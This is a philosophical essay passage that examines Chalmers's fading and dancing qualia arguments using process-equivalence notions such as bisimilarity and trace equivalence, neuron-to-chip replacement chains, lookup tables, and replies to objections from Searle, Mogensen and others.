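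Bloom and colleagues describe two communication links that each deliver a message after a delay or report that they have lost it. One can lose a message only during the delay, while the other can also lose it on receipt. The links are not bisimilar, but no GSOS context distinguishes them. Suppose two nerve fibres differed in this way, the rest of the brain was a GSOS context, and the traces of the whole brain included the signals on which the person's judgments depend. Replacing one fibre with the other would then not change which judgments the person could make.

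The replacement argument therefore limits both how coarse and how fine the equivalence can be. It must be fine enough that equivalent parts are interchangeable. But if the rest of the brain cannot detect a difference between two small parts, the dancing qualia argument implies that the difference has no noticeable effect on experience. A functionalist who wants to require bisimilarity for small parts must therefore either show that the rest of the brain can detect the extra distinctions or give a different argument.

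### Neurons as parts

Brains probably provide fewer kinds of context than the GSOS format allows. A brain cannot copy a neuron in the middle of its activity and run both copies. A neuron also does not normally wait for its neighbours to be ready before it fires, as a CSP process would.

Suppose every part accepts every signal at every step. Refusing a signal then means not responding to it, which traces record if their labels pair inputs with outputs. For example, after a, the part a(b+c) always responds to b, while ab+ac sometimes ignores it, so their traces now differ. A network of such parts can't get stuck, and the sequences of signals it can produce depend only on the traces of its parts, so trace equivalence is already a congruence for simple wiring of this kind.

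If the parts are also deterministic, the choice of equivalence makes no difference, because a chip with the same traces as a neuron is then bisimilar to it, by Park's theorem. Bisimilarity is a congruence for all three classes of contexts, so replacing the neuron with the chip yields a bisimilar brain whichever class the rest of the brain belongs to. The right input/output function is then enough, as Chalmers says.

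The interface still matters, because the traces have to include every way a neuron affects the rest of the brain. Chalmers gives the chips devices that convert chemical as well as electrical signals, and says that if glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, play a role, they should be replaced too. A chip that matched only the electrical signals might have the wrong input/output function even if it produced every spike at the right time.

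If neurons respond partly by chance, the chip must also match the probability of each response, which none of these equivalences requires. Otherwise, replacing many neurons could completely change what a person is likely to say.

### How far a chain of replacements reaches

The argument covers only systems joined by a chain of small replacements, and some equivalent systems have no such chain between them. The ring and the counter are two-cell devices with isomorphic transition systems, and each has a lamp that flashes when both cells hold 0. Suppose we try to turn one into the other by replacing a single cell at a time:

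| Cell x from | Cell y from | Successive values of xy | Lamp flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ring | ring | 00, 01, 11, 10, then 00 again | every four steps |
| counter | ring | 00, 01, 11, then 00 again | every three steps |
| ring | counter | 00, 01, 10, then 01 again | only at the start |
| counter | counter | 00, 01, 10, 11, then 00 again | every four steps |

Both mixed devices behave differently from the originals, so one-cell replacements give no reason to think that the ring and the counter would have the same experience, if they had any. But if the whole ring were a small part of a brain and affected the rest only through its lamp, a surgeon could replace it with the counter in one operation, and the dancing argument would apply.

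The argument therefore lets us ignore more internal structure if we can replace more of the system at once. Chalmers says that replacing a fifth or a quarter of the system, instead of a tenth, might be acceptable. If we replaced half, flipping the switch might create a new person, and we shouldn't be surprised if that person noticed no change.

A chain of replacements can also lead to a lookup table. Suppose we first replace each neuron with a table of its responses to every history of inputs. If the neurons are deterministic, this preserves the organization at the level of neurons. We then merge two neighbouring tables into one that lists the responses of the pair, and continue until a single table remains. Each merger preserves the outward behaviour but reduces the number of components, so it changes the functional organization in Chalmers's sense. In Chalmers's own extreme case, tiny people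 replace the neurons and gradually take over one another's jobs until one of them does everything, but their written record of every component's state preserves the organization.

But the dancing argument makes it hard to reject all the mergers. Suppose a single table replaces a region that processes colour and makes up less than a tenth of the brain. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before and makes the same judgments about red. If the colours changed, the person couldn't notice, just as they couldn't if a chip had replaced the region. Anyone who trusts the argument for chips should therefore accept that the table leaves colour experience unchanged, as in the case of the feedforward implant for hearing. Chalmers can't easily object that the table would be too big, since he says a lack of room for a silicon replacement wouldn't clearly affect the force of the thought experiment.

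Later mergers absorb the regions that form judgments, so the argument then depends on what a judgment is. If making a judgment is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, judgments survive every merger, and the argument extends to the complete lookup table. If it requires a certain kind of processing, judgments may disappear along with experience, as they do when someone falls asleep. In that case no one would be wrong about their experience, and there would be no absurdity. The argument therefore supports the consciousness of a complete lookup table only for someone who is already a behaviourist about judgment.

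### Objections and replies

Searle imagines a patient who goes blind as chips replace their brain, but who hears their own voice say that they see a red object and can't stop it. The patient is right about their experience but can't express it. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system's processing corresponds to the patient's horrified new beliefs, since the remaining neurons do just what they did before. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on how a system functions. Searle could deny that they do, but would then have to say that replacing neurons with silicon can completely change what people believe without changing any of the processing in their brains.

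Others point to people with blindness denial, who believe they see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is as good as anyone's. But a sceptic can ask why we should trust Joe's judgments. Someone who doubts that Robot is conscious already disregards Robot's reports of vivid experience, and Joe makes the same reports because of the same functional organization. Chalmers would say that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious and so should be able to judge his own experience. Yet all the evidence that rational beings judge their experience well comes from creatures with neurons. This seems to be the most serious objection to the fading argument, although it gives no positive reason to think that Joe's experience would fade.

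Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that the second argument equivocates. One distinction it certainly needs is between a change of experience and an experience of change. Suppose that after the switch the person sees blue and also remembers having seen blue a moment ago. The colour has changed, but the person never experiences one colour giving way to another. This makes the case less bizarre than colours dancing before someone's eyes, but it would still mean that an attentive person could fail to notice a large change in their experience, which is what Chalmers finds implausible.

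The fading argument allows experience to fade by degrees and rejects the intermediate cases because of Joe's mistakes. Chalmers points out that it does not assume that small steps never matter. In this it differs from a fallacious argument it may resemble, that one grain of sand is a heap because taking a grain from a heap always leaves a heap.

Perhaps no chip could do a neuron's job, for example because what neurons do is uncomputable. Chalmers says that there is little evidence for this, and that the principle would be unaffected because it applies only to functional copies. But the principle would then imply nothing about silicon. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only systems of neurons, glia and the like can have the organization that consciousness requires.

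Chalmers also admits some loopholes. A circuit that runs much more slowly than the brain cannot take over from a neural one, so we have to slow down the rest of the system before flipping the switch. This leaves open whether a change of speed could itself alter experience. A switch also cannot change a system's history, so the dancing argument does not rule out that physical twins born in different hemispheres see different colours. Chalmers considers both possibilities arbitrary, along with the idea that inversions might occur only at the edge of the visual field, where we are not paying attention.

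The dancing argument does not quite establish that E(x) = E(y), because very small differences in experience are harder to exclude. Suppose that two functional copies see slightly different shades of dark red, with nine shades between them so similar that nobody can tell neighbouring ones apart. Each tenth of the replacement could then shift the shade by one step, and the person would rightly notice nothing. Chalmers replies that if colour experience depends mainly on one small area of the brain, a single switch could replace the whole area, and the person would then notice any difference large enough to detect. This narrows the gap considerably, but a smaller difference could still remain.
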